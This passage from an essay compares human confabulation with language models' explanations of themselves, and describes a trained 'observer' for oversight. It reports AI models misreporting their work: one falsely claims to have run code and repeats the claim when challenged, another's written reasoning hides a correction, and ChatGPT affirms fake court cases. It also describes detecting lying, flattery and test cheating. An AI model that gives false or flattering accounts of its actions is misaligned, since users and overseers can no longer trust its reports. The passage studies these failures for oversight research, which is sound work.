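Chacón Sartori instead uses mental terms only for how a system functions, without claiming that it has any inner experience. But calling a system "sincere" in that sense requires a behavioural test, like the choice between tying a shoe and screwing in a light bulb. The paralysed patients who chose the shoe were acting on what they said.

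One example suggests that a model can fail such a test. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), the open model Qwen3.6-27B falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user questioned it. The researchers had also trained the same network to answer questions about the assistant in a separate role, called the observer. In that role, it correctly said that the code had not run. It may have worked this out from the conversation, but either way the network had enough information to contradict what it told the user. The model was more like the patients who denied their paralysis but acted as if they knew about it than like those who chose the shoe.

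### Whether anything checks the story

The failed-checking account applies to language models only if something in them does the checking. For people, Barez and colleagues mention the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that signals errors and conflicts.

Language models correct some errors but may not mention the correction in their explanations. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13. A few lines later it adds up the sides using 13 without mentioning the change, so its answer is right but its written account is wrong. Moscovitch's patient H.W. did almost the reverse. He admitted that his story sounded strange but did not change it.

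Asking the model to check itself may not help. Sarkar recounts how New York lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given them were real. It answered that they were, and the lawyers cited them in court, but the cases did not exist. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) also found that a model tended to stick to its own earlier answer when it could see it, but this tendency almost disappeared when the model was told that the answer came from another model. Some of Marcel's paralysed patients also judged themselves more generously than they judged the examiner.

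The observer is an attempt to build the missing check. The researchers trained it to answer questions about the assistant and rewarded it only for accuracy, judged by what the assistant did. They then tested whether it could detect behaviour such as lying, flattery and cheating at coding tasks. They scored each method by how often it rated a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour above a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

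| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Separate observer, speaking about the assistant in the third person | 0.907 |
| Same kind of training, but the assistant answers about itself | 0.877 |
| A more capable outside model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The observer uses the same weights and activations as the assistant. Most of its advantage over the untrained assistant came from training it to use them accurately, and giving it a separate role added a little more. It is the clearest example of a separate explaining system among these cases, since it has its own channel and training rewards it only for explaining. Yet it is more accurate than the assistant, whereas Gazzaniga's interpreter goes wrong because it is cut off from the right hemisphere.

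The observer does not do quite what a healthy person's checking does, because the assistant never sees the observer's answers and so they cannot stop it from telling a false story. The comparison with outside models also does not prove that access to the activations made the difference. The two trained outside models came from other model families and did worse than an outside model without that training, so the training data may have suited them badly. When the methods reasoned before answering, an outside model reading the conversation did about as well as the observer. A stricter test would train a near-identical copy of the assistant on the same data and let it see only the conversation.
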